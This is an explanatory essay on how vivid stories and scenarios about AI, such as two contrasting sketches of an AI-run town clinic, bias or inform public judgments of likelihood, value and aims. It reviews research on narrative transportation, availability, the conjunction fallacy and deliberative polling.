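# How vivid stories bias and inform public judgments about which AI futures to want

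## What the question is and the terms it needs

Narrative persuasion is the influence of stories on what people believe and want. Social psychologists and communication researchers have studied it in health campaigns, advertising, fiction and film. The same influence matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because few people can examine for themselves the futures that engineers and governments discuss. Many meet those futures in films, novels and scenarios. A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, told as a sequence of events, whether or not its author offers it as a forecast. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field, describe a story as having characters, events that unfold over time, and links of cause and effect between those events. A list of arguments about AI is therefore not a story, while a sketch of two paragraphs can be one.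 Consider a hopeful sketch:

> In 2041 an AI system named Harbour runs the clinics of a coastal town. It reads scans, plans treatment and orders medicines better than any doctor. Marit, a fifty-year-old nurse, spends her mornings visiting patients at home, because Harbour now does the paperwork that used to fill them. In March Harbour recommends closing the maternity ward. The town council goes through the reasons, holds a meeting in the school hall and votes to keep the ward open. Harbour draws up a new budget overnight. Marit's daughter gives birth on the ward in June.

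And a dark one:

> In 2041 an AI system named Harbour runs the clinics of a coastal town. It reads scans, plans treatment and orders medicines, all better than any doctor. Marit, a fifty-year-old nurse, lost her job last spring, when the owners could find no task that still needed her. In March Harbour recommends closing the maternity ward. Nobody on the town council can check its reasons any more, and the ward shuts within a week. In June Marit's daughter goes into labour during a storm, with the road to the city under water.

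Both sketches involve the same machine with the same abilities. They differ in whether anyone can overrule it, what happens to Marit's job, and where the story ends. Neither sketch gives any evidence that one town is more likely than the other.

### Likelihood, value and aim

Reading either sketch may change a reader's judgment of likelihood (how likely such a town is), of value (how good it would be to live there), or of aim (whether her government should work towards it or pay to avoid it). A researcher who asks only how she feels about AI cannot tell which judgment changed.

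People judge how likely an AI future is separately from how good or bad it would be. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 short statements, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The ratings included how likely each development was and how positive or negative it would be if it happened. Among the public, a person's average likelihood rating barely predicted their average value rating: the correlation was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the experts it was 0.39, so those who expected more of these developments also tended to welcome them more. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings statement by statement,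 again for 1,100 Germans and 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in value, and likelihood had no significant relation to it. So a study that finds a story makes a dark future seem more likely doesn't show how bad people think that future would be.

A person's prediction can also differ from their aim. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes separate survey items on whether human doctors will still be better than AI systems at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years and whether the respondent would still want a human doctor to do it. Someone could finish the hopeful sketch convinced that Harbour will outdo every human doctor, yet still want a human doctor to manage their treatment.

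Willingness to pay is a further complication, which the economist Charles Jones has analyzed for the risk that AI kills everyone. US regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000 (Gilson 2026). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones's paper, notes that this exceeds a year's economic output per person. A person can therefore reasonably want to spend heavily to prevent a disaster she thinks very unlikely. Yet when Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending was zero in about a third of them, either because the risk was negligible or because the effort would not work (Gilson 2026). Judgments of aim therefore depend on whether anything would help, as well as on likelihood and value. Because the dark sketch shows no way out, it could both persuade a reader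 that the bad town is coming and leave her less willing to pay to prevent it.

### Absorption, objections, vividness and drama

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story that engages attention, mental imagery and feeling together. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced the standard measure, in which readers rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. A reader of the dark sketch who pictures the flooded road, fears for the daughter and fails to notice someone entering the room would score high. Later work treats absorption as varying from moment to moment. Green and Appel describe film studies in which attention narrowed at the suspenseful points, and another study in which the more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world.

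Counterarguing is thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. A reader counterargues when she wonders why no inspector stopped a clinic that nobody could check, or why the hospital did not send a helicopter. Green and Brock proposed that transported readers counterargue less.

Vividness is a property of the description, unlike transportation, which happens in the reader. A description is more vivid the more concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture it is, regardless of how well supported it is. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes the definition most researchers use, from the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, which says that vivid information is "emotionally interesting, concrete and imagery-provoking", and close to the reader in space, time or the senses. Experimenters have made messages more vivid by adding photographs, replacing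 abstract words with concrete ones, or telling one person's story instead of giving statistics. "Travel times to obstetric care rose after the closure" is a pallid version of the last lines of the dark sketch. The flooded road would be just as vivid if the chance of such a night were one in a million.

A dramatic artefact is an answer that comes from how a story is told (its ending, hero, conflict or forced choice) rather than from what the person values. The dark sketch breaks off with the daughter in labour. Suppose a researcher then asks a reader whether the law should keep AI from running clinics. If she says yes, but would have said no had the sketch run one sentence longer and the ambulance got through, her answer is an artefact of the ending. A question that offers only "keep Harbour" or "keep the ward" could produce another artefact, since the council in the hopeful sketch keeps both.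 But a story can also bring out something the reader cares about anyway, such as somebody in the town being able to check the machine. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the drama while keeping the issue the same.

### Considered judgment

People usually compare a reaction of this kind with a considered judgment. John Rawls made the phrase common in philosophy, using it for moral judgments made in conditions that are unlikely to distort them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out his conditions. The person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly. The remaining judgments are the starting point for a longer process, in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles to each other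 until they agree. Considered judgments stay open to revision throughout, and a person can meet every condition and still be badly mistaken.

If the dark sketch has worked as its writer intended, a reader who has just finished it is upset and so fails at least one of these tests. She probably fails another, because almost everyone has something to gain or lose from the future of AI. Confidence is also a poor guide, because a persuasive event can raise it. Some philosophers also object that the confidence test may exclude hesitant judgments that deserve consideration.

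The political scientist James Fishkin applied this philosophical idea to opinion surveys. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small moderated groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. *Considered Opinions*, an account of the method in Britain, explains that an ordinary poll is designed to show what the public thinks now, however little thought lies behind it. A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think with more information and effort. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin describes the result as an answer to what should be done, including whether the public on reflection prefers one goal to another and thinks it worth the cost. The method is therefore relevant to judgments about aims, which experts on the technology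 have no special authority to settle.

Rawls described a state that one person could reach alone, whereas Fishkin describes an organised event that produces a spread of opinion across a sample. Fishkin also allows participants to have a stake in the question, which suits a subject in which everybody has one. In both uses, a considered judgment is a view that a person still holds after learning the relevant facts, hearing opposing reasons and having time to reflect. For the reader of the dark sketch, it would be the view of Harbour they still held after being briefed on how such systems fail, reading the hopeful sketch and waiting a few days.

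### Three designs of study

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, for example giving the dark sketch to some and a text about gardening to others. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their later answers that is too large for chance comes from the texts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used this design to study how chatbots change political views. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the control group chatted about travel. The travel chats mattered because half of the policy topics were about chatbots, and simply using one might have changed people's opinions on those topics.

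A correlational survey records, say, which films people have watched and how much they worry about AI, and looks for a pattern without assigning anyone to watch a particular film. If viewers of dark films worry more, the films may have worried them, but it is equally possible that worried people choose dark films, or that age or temperament influences both. An experiment can also contain a correlation. Green and Brock measured how absorbed their readers were in a story and found that the more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's, but the researchers had not assigned readers to be more or less absorbed. In their fourth experiment they varied absorption directly, through reading instructions, which is stronger evidence that absorption changes beliefs.

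A before-and-after study puts the same questions to the same people twice. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that advanced AI could end humanity and Kestin presented counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. On a separate question about aims, the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The audience had chosen to come, roughly half of those present are missing from the matched figures, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer that the talk favoured, as the study acknowledges. Because there was no control group, the study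 shows that answers changed over the evening but not how much of the change came from the arguments, the occasion or the act of answering twice.

### Reading an effect size

Researchers often report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread around their average. An effect of 0.2 SD usually counts as small and 0.5 SD as medium.

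Suppose people rate the likelihood of the dark town from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. An effect of 0.3 SD is then 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, so if the gardening group averages 50, the dark-sketch group averages 57.5. Most of the two groups' answers still overlap. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the dark-sketch group gives a higher figure than a random person from the gardening group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The same shift looks larger when a decision depends on a threshold, because the share of people answering above 50 rises from 50% to about 62%.

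These figures are realistic. Blondé and Girandola pooled experiments that compared vivid with pallid messages and found an average effect on attitudes of 0.31 standard deviations (SD). In the German survey comparing the public with experts, the public's ratings of value had an SD of about 29 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so an effect of 0.3 SD would be nearly 9 points.

An average change can hide very different patterns of individual change. At the Harvard talk, the mean rose by about six points although 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Hewitt and colleagues report that views on national policy questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure measures how far individuals moved in either direction, so it cannot be compared with a 7.5-point gap between group averages, where opposite movements cancel out.

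### Influence and error

These numbers don't show whether a story has done harm. A reader might put the likelihood of the dark town at 20% before the sketch and 30% after it. She may never have considered that a council could lose the ability to check a machine's advice, and on reflection she may find that a real danger, in which case she has learned something. Or she may have added ten points because the flooded road is easy to picture. A questionnaire records the same ten points in both cases. A change of mind after a story is evidence that the story had influence, but showing that the change was an error requires further evidence.

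Writers on AI persuasion face the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they endorse as their own. The two differ in how they change a person's mind, and the direction of the change doesn't show which one occurred. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that people can move in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance after hearing faulty arguments or only one side.

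Events can eventually show whether a judgment of likelihood was wrong, even if not until 2041. No outcome can settle judgments of value and aim in this way, so a researcher who calls a reader's new goal a mistake needs some other standard. Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as theirs, comparing the opinion changes that chatbots produced with those in earlier polls on the same 65 proposals. On average, the changes tended to run in the same direction, but the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, and the chatbot conversations had not. The two methods could therefore move opinion in the same direction overall while differing in whose opinions they changed.

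The answers people give before reading any story need the same scrutiny. A UK survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, summarised in the 2024 mapping study by Brauner and colleagues, identified eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. A quarter of its respondents associated AI mainly with robots. Someone who has read neither sketch still has ideas about AI from other sources. Her first answer is a baseline for measuring change, but it may be no closer to her considered judgment than her second.

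## Why a story might lower scrutiny and why it might teach

Neither sketch of Harbour contains any evidence, so if a reader changes her mind after one of them, something else must have moved her. Psychologists have studied two possible causes. A reader absorbed in a story may raise fewer objections to it, and an event she can easily picture may seem more likely to her. Both accounts are mainly about error. Some philosophers hold that fiction can also teach, and they base their case on some of the same features of stories, above all feeling and concrete detail.

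### The absorbed reader

Green and Brock followed their scale for absorption with the transportation-imagery model in 2002. As Isberner, Richter and colleagues explain in *Empowering Stories* (2018), the model has five postulates and attributes the persuasive power of stories to absorption and vivid mental images. The first postulate limits the model to narratives that evoke images and touch on something the reader believes. The second, which is central to the theory, is that the images change her beliefs to the extent that she is absorbed. The other three concern what makes absorption more likely: the reader's skill at forming mental images, the craft of the story, and the medium and surroundings in which she encounters it.

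A reader of the dark sketch would focus on Marit and her daughter, which would leave her less attention for what she knows about hospitals. She would picture the flooded road and feel afraid. Absorbed in the story, she would have little attention left for objections, and objecting would spoil the experience anyway. She wouldn't conclude that Harbour exists. According to research that Green and Appel review, readers tend to adopt claims that are not tied to a story's setting and leave the details behind. She is therefore likely to come away with a general belief, such as that a council that relies on an AI system will lose the ability to check it.

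If the model is right, more absorbed readers should change their views more, and distraction should weaken the effect. Labeling a story "fiction" should make little difference, since people become absorbed in stories they find plausible, whether or not they are factual. A reader's own experience can strengthen the effect when the story brings back matching memories. But a midwife who knows how wards actually close may start to read critically and stop being absorbed.

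The second model began as an extension of an older theory of open persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model. In that theory, people "elaborate" on a message, or think it through, when they are able to and when the issue affects their money, time or other interests. Their attitude then depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts they have as they weigh the arguments. When they don't elaborate, they rely on surface cues, such as the presence of an expert. Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues point out in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014) that stories fit this theory badly, because film audiences seldom have anything personal at stake but are still far more engrossed than people listening to a speech.

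*Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood* (Slater and Rouner, 2002) extends the older model to entertainment-education, the practice of putting health or social lessons into popular drama. In this version, interest in the story replaces personal stake. An appealing plot, good production and an unobtrusive message draw viewers in. They follow the characters' fortunes and begin to share their point of view. Arguing with the message would mean stepping out of the story, so viewers mostly don't, and their attitudes can move towards positions they would have rejected in a leaflet.

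The two models differ on which readers a story is likely to change. If stories persuade mainly by suppressing objections, as Slater and Rouner's account suggests, the dark sketch should most affect an AI enthusiast, who starts with the most objections, and it should affect her less once she notices that somebody is trying to persuade her. If images and feelings also build belief directly, as Green and Brock hold, the sketch should equally affect a reader who had no opinion about clinics and so no objections to suppress. A pooled analysis that Green and Appel cite counts against the expectation that noticing weakens the effect, because stories met with less resistance than other messages even when their purpose was obvious.

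An absorbed reader may also keep objecting, but to the wrong thing. Green and Appel note that people can argue with a character without disputing the story as a whole. For example, a reader could be furious with the owners of Harbour's clinics and never ask whether any law would let a ward shut within a week.

When people scrutinise a case less, its quality matters less. Green and Appel describe work by Krause and Rucker in which stories reduced people's processing of arguments. This suggests that a story helps a weak case, but that a strong one may be more persuasive as plain facts. A government with sound reasons for inspecting AI-run clinics could therefore persuade fewer people by dramatising those reasons than by stating them plainly.

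### How an easy picture becomes a likely one

Neither model specifies whether the changed belief is about likelihood, value or aim. For likelihood, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave a more specific account in 1973. They proposed that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named availability. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall or construct.

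*Judgment under Uncertainty*, from 1974, includes a demonstration in which people estimated how many different committees of a given size one can form from ten people. The answer is 45 for both committees of two and committees of eight, because each choice of eight leaves out exactly two. But small committees are much easier to picture, and people's median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

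An AI future has no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely a seemingly unique event is by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, but a single compelling story can make it seem probable. That story may then make it harder to think of others, particularly those with different endings. They thought many readers would have noticed that accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one, though they offered this as common experience, not data. A scenario writer constructs the story for the reader. After the dark sketch, a reader can picture a town with an unaccountable clinic much more easily than one where the clinic and council muddle along.

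They also observed that people dwell on very good and very bad outcomes, which makes both come to mind more easily. How much an outcome matters can therefore affect how likely it seems. The German mapping study doesn't rule out this effect, although it found no significant relation between likelihood and value. Very good and very bad developments could both seem more likely than neutral ones, and the two effects would cancel in a test for a linear relation.

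A writer can also make a scenario seem more likely by adding events, even though each added event can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together.

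The same researchers found that an added cause or motive raises the estimate most when people find it reasonable but would not have thought of it themselves. Good scenario writers look for causes like this. When the researchers added a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, estimates rose only from 0.22% to 0.36%. They suspected that the effect was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

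A scenario can teach by supplying a cause that the reader had overlooked. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland may have received a useful reminder of how relations might break down, and the mistake may have been the other group's, for not thinking of Poland. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. But this explanation doesn't cover cases in which one person sees both options. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second.

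The error also depends on how the question is asked. In the heart-attack problem, 65% of students made the error when asked for percentages, but 25% did when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed whether such results show real biases. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgments of frequency show large and systematic biases too. Either way, counting seems to help, so a reader of the dark sketch might ask in how many of 100 such towns the council would lose the ability to check Harbour, and in how many of those the ward would also close.

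### Long chains and many paths

The gap between how likely a story feels and how likely it is can widen with every step. Suppose the dark town requires eight things to happen:

1. AI systems outperform doctors.
2. Clinics hand treatment over to them.
3. The owners dismiss the nurses.
4. The council loses the staff who could check the system.
5. The law lets owners act on its advice alone.
6. The system recommends closing the ward.
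7. Nobody stops the closure.
8. No other ward opens nearby.

Give each step an 85% chance, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27.

The chance falls to 52% after four steps and 27% after eight. A reader who accepts each step may feel that she has agreed to a probable story, even though the odds are nearly three to one against the town coming about. Each step would need a chance of about 92% for the whole chain to be as likely as not. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests that the fallacy could lead futurists to produce detailed histories of the future, and audiences to accept large bundles of unsupported claims with a few strong-sounding ones in the middle.

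The condition "assuming that all the earlier ones have happened" matters because earlier steps can make later ones more likely. For example, a council that has lost its inspectors is more likely to let the next bad decision through. A critic who estimates the probability of each step in isolation and then multiplies them can make the whole chain look much less likely than it is.

People can also make the opposite error of rejecting a story and assuming that its outcome is ruled out too. For example, a town might lose control of its clinics in five separate ways: a sale to a foreign owner, an emergency law, the retirement of the last staff who understood the system, an insurer's demand or a secret contract. If each has a 6% chance and no two can happen together, the chance that the town loses control is 5 × 0.06 = 30%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. The outcome is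 therefore roughly as likely as the eight-step story, even though each path is unlikely. Ruling out one path removes at most six points and leaves about 24%.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios think an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, is more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A critic who finds a weak step in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in 2025, therefore weakens that story much more than the general claim that AI development could go badly.

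### Films as evidence, and what drama leaves out

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject is about stories that nobody offered as forecasts. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he recalls that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard about was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The people who said this did not believe the films, but he argues that they used them like historical cases from another planet, asking "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" Screenwriters invented that war, and they could have done so whether or not real AI systems were likely to start one.

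A storyteller also has to choose one future and describe it in detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings. A forecaster can instead give one possibility a 30% chance and another 20%, and can admit to not knowing.

Yudkowsky argues that someone who starts by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the evidence needed to justify the question. The film's world is one of an enormous number of possible futures, and most of the evidence needed to establish it goes into singling it out from the rest. He measures evidence in bits, each of which rules out half of the remaining possibilities. A claim that takes 100 bits to establish needs about 98 before it deserves separate attention. The film also suggests a war and the question of who will win, which draws attention away from the variety of minds that engineers could build.

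Even on this argument, fiction has some use in forecasting. Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices can count as a sign of what the author expects, and Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. Yudkowsky also describes how people talk from memory, and he doesn't measure how much a film shifts anyone's estimate.

Drama affects which futures audiences see. Yudkowsky's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film about humankind suddenly going extinct, without warning and without a successor. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but said it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Such a film would lack elements that stories usually need. Van Laer and colleagues list a climax among a story's essential elements, along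 with an outcome that usually comes from the characters resolving some misfortune. Green and Appel report that shifts of emotion, such as from fear to relief, also go with deeper absorption.

A good, peaceful future offers little of this. If Harbour works well, the council inspects it every spring and nothing goes wrong, the story has no plot. Even the hopeful sketch needed a threat to the maternity ward. George Orwell made a similar complaint in his 1943 essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, arguing that writers can describe happiness as relief from some evil but make permanent happiness dull. If people judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind, a future that few writers have made vivid will tend to seem less likely than it is. It will also be at a disadvantage when people say which future they want, because they will have only a vague idea of it.

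Selecting stories for conflict is different from selecting them for bad endings. Bostrom gives the example of a terrible future that film-makers avoid, while Isberner and colleagues describe a popular plot, in which a hero overcomes adversity, that favours a good future. Stories tend to leave out uneventful futures and those that nobody could fight. Audiences may therefore overrate both the chance of open war with machines and the chance that a few brave people would win it. Counting plots can test whether the supply of stories is skewed, but testing whether that skews beliefs requires separate evidence.

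### The case for learning from fiction

Philosophers often reason from invented cases. It doesn't matter that the runaway trolley never existed, because the case is meant to test a principle, not to forecast anything. Noël Carroll, a philosopher of art, has defended some literary fictions as thought experiments of this kind. Suppose a reader believes that a clinic is good if it treats patients better than any doctor could. The dark sketch describes such a clinic in a town that can no longer refuse its advice. If she finds that town unacceptable, her principle was incomplete, however unlikely the town is.

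Fiction may also show what it would be like to live through an outcome. A report might say that automation will change the work of nurses. In the hopeful sketch, nurses spend their mornings visiting patients at home, and a nurse reading it can ask herself whether she would like that. In 4TU.Ethics' *Feeling the Future* (2026), the researcher Vivian Brunsberg argues that scenarios make uncertain technologies tangible and so prompt an emotional response, which can reveal what a person cares about. She draws on the philosopher Sabine Roeser, who treats emotions as a source of insight in decisions about risk. Unease about an experimental treatment, for example, may point to a concern for safety. Brunsberg wants people to examine the reasons for their first reactions, and then to revise the scenario or write another.

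If availability leads people to overrate dangers they can picture, it should also lead them to underrate dangers they can't. *Judgment under Uncertainty* draws this conclusion about risks that are hard to conceive of. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. No one has yet experienced the worst that AI could do, so a story might correct a real blind spot. Whether it does depends on the reader's initial estimate of the danger. If the best-supported estimate is 20%, a story that adds ten percentage points improves the judgment of a reader who began at 5% and worsens that of one who began at 30%. Because the story raises both readers' estimates, the 20% figure has to come from some other source.

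The most ambitious defence of stories comes from Martha Nussbaum, in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) and *Poetic Justice* (1995). She argues that moral understanding takes both correct principles and the ability to notice what matters in a particular situation, and that novels exercise this ability by making readers attend closely to individual lives. Her main example in *Poetic Justice* is Dickens's *Hard Times*, in which a schoolmaster tells Sissy Jupe that 500 of 100,000 people at sea drowned or burned to death, and asks for the percentage. Sissy answers that it is nothing to the relations and friends of the people who were killed. Her answer is wrong as arithmetic, but Nussbaum argues that someone who knew only the percentage would also have missed something.

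Nussbaum holds that emotions contain judgments about what is important, so a reader who feels nothing for Marit's daughter may have failed to see what is at stake. This conflicts with Rawls's test, which sets aside judgments people make when frightened or upset. She narrows the conflict by borrowing Adam Smith's judicious spectator, who feels for the people involved but has no personal stake in the result. A novel puts its reader in roughly that position. Nussbaum also doesn't want novels to replace rules or economic analysis, and she expects readers to test their responses in discussion with others.

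Gregory Currie doubts much of this in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He accepts that people sometimes learn from fiction, but thinks defenders of the idea have claimed far more than they have shown. A reader's feeling that she has gained an insight is poor evidence that she has. Philosophers and scientists examine each other's thought experiments, pare them down and try variations, whereas a novel's power often depends on details that can't be removed without weakening it. Currie also finds no good reason to assume that talented novelists understand the human mind unusually well. The practice of fiction rewards stories that seem true to their readers, and has nothing like the checks scientists use to find mistakes.

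These doubts are most serious for claims about what it would be like to live in an AI future. Dickens's readers could compare his industrial towns with real ones. No one has lived beside Harbour, so the story's author has to guess how it would feel, and a wrong guess can be as vivid as a right one. Parts of the guess can still be checked. Nurses have lost their jobs before and towns have lost maternity wards, and people who went through this can say whether Marit's reaction is realistic. The doubts are less serious for the thought experiment about the good clinic, because the reader only has to find that her principle gives an answer she cannot accept, and the two sketches already provide a variation to test it on.

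### Where each argument applies

The case against stories is strongest when people use them to judge how likely an event is. Availability, the conjunction fallacy and Yudkowsky's argument all concern people who treat an imagined event as evidence that it will happen. A story can still suggest a path that nobody had considered, as the invasion of Poland may have done for the forecasters, but any estimate of its likelihood has to come from other evidence.

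When the judgment is about value, it matters much less that Harbour is invented, since a person can judge how good a town would be without believing in it. The danger is that the story leaves things out. The dark sketch gives Marit a name and a daughter but never mentions the patients who are alive because the machine reads scans better than any doctor, and an absorbed reader may not notice the omission. The reader may also learn about her own life and not about society as a whole. *Same story, different attitude*, an exploratory study of 100 people who read a story about binge drinking, proposed that absorption shapes general evaluations, while personal evaluations come from a different process, in which the reader uses the story as a simulation. If this is right, a story could show someone what losing the ward would mean to her and still mislead her about what AI-run clinics would mean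 for a country.

Stories can also mislead people about what to aim for, because a plot usually settles in advance what they can do about the outcome. An adventure film, for example, may offer a remedy that depends on a single hero. Even a reader who has learned something true about value can then choose badly. Suppose two dangers would be equally terrible, but one has a 2% chance of happening and is the subject of a famous film, while the other has a 10% chance and no film. If a government can afford to halve the chance of only one, choosing the first lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and choosing the second lowers it by five. A voter who has seen the film may be right about how terrible the first danger would be and still support the policy that reduces the risk by only a fifth as much.

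## Laboratory tests of absorption and scrutiny

Green and Brock tested their theory in four experiments with students at Ohio State University. In the first three, everyone read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. A college student named Joan is at a shopping mall with her little sister Katie when a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Green and Brock wanted to know whether absorbed readers would come to believe that malls are dangerous or that hospitals should supervise their patients more closely, even though the story doesn't argue for either claim.

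Scores on their absorption scale can range from 15 to 105. Some statements concern attention ("I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", where agreement lowers the score), some concern feeling, and four ask how vividly the reader pictured particular characters. As a check, 38 students read either the murder story or a version of equal length in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles. Readers of the murder story scored 73.9 on average, and readers of the other version scored 62.3.

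After reading, the students answered two questions about likelihood, namely how often someone in the United States dies in a stabbing and how likely such a death is at an Ohio mall. Two more questions were about policy, and so about aims: whether psychiatric patients who live in an institution should be free to go out during the day, and whether those with passes should go unsupervised. The students also answered questions about whether the world is just and one about whether crime pays.

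Green and Brock then divided the readers at the middle absorption score and compared the two halves. The table shows the differences between the halves' published averages, converted into standard deviations. A positive figure means the more absorbed half agreed more with what the story implied.

| Belief | Experiment 1 (97 students) | Experiment 2 (69 students) | Experiment 3 (274 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
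| Stabbings are common | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Psychiatric patients need more restriction | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The world is unjust | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Crime doesn't pay | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

All twelve gaps are in the predicted direction, and for each belief the three experiments together make chance an unlikely explanation. But most of the gaps are small, and several could be due to chance on their own. The gap in the perceived likelihood of stabbings was steadier than the gap in views on the patient policy, which shrank to about 0.15 SD after the first experiment. All three experiments compared readers of the same story with each other and had no group that read something else, so they can't show how much the story changed anyone's beliefs.

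### Why the absorbed readers might have agreed anyway

People who already thought the world was violent might have found the murder story more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, and students who were more absorbed changed their beliefs about psychiatric patients and justice more. This makes it less likely that agreement caused the absorption, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule it out.

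A third factor could also increase both absorption and belief change. A careful reader may picture the scene better and also notice more of what it implies. Personal experience could have a similar effect. A nurse who lost her job to software would probably be more absorbed than most people in the dark sketch of Harbour, and might also have more reasons to update her views. Melanie Green's later study, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, has a similar ambiguity. Its 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity's reunion, and the more absorbed among them found the story more realistic. Absorption may have made the story seem real, or the students may have become absorbed because it already seemed real.

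Random assignment would spread the careful readers and the former nurses evenly across the groups. But to attribute a difference in beliefs to absorption, researchers would still have to show that their instructions changed absorption and nothing else that affects beliefs.

In their second experiment, Green and Brock told one group to read like actors preparing a role ("You are now Joan Mason!"), another to read attentively, and a third to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader, which should have kept them from becoming absorbed in the story. Absorption scores averaged 73.9 for the first group, 70.7 for the second and 65.0 for the third. This was the expected order, but the differences could have been due to chance, and beliefs did not differ by instruction. Several people in the third group said they got caught up in the story and couldn't keep looking for difficult words. In a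 third experiment, Green and Brock repeated the first two instructions with many more students and again found no effect on absorption.

The fourth experiment used a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on the ice. The boy makes a knife but can't bring himself to kill the dog, the dog doesn't attack him, and a pilot rescues them after seeing the sun glint on the discarded knife. Students had to confirm that they understood their instructions before they began. This time the word-hunt lowered absorption, which averaged 59.0 among the word-hunters and 63.8 among ordinary readers. On a seven-point scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, ordinary readers averaged 4.86, word-hunters 4.65, and students who had read an unrelated story or none at all 4.50. The gap between ordinary readers and word-hunters is about a third of a standard deviation.

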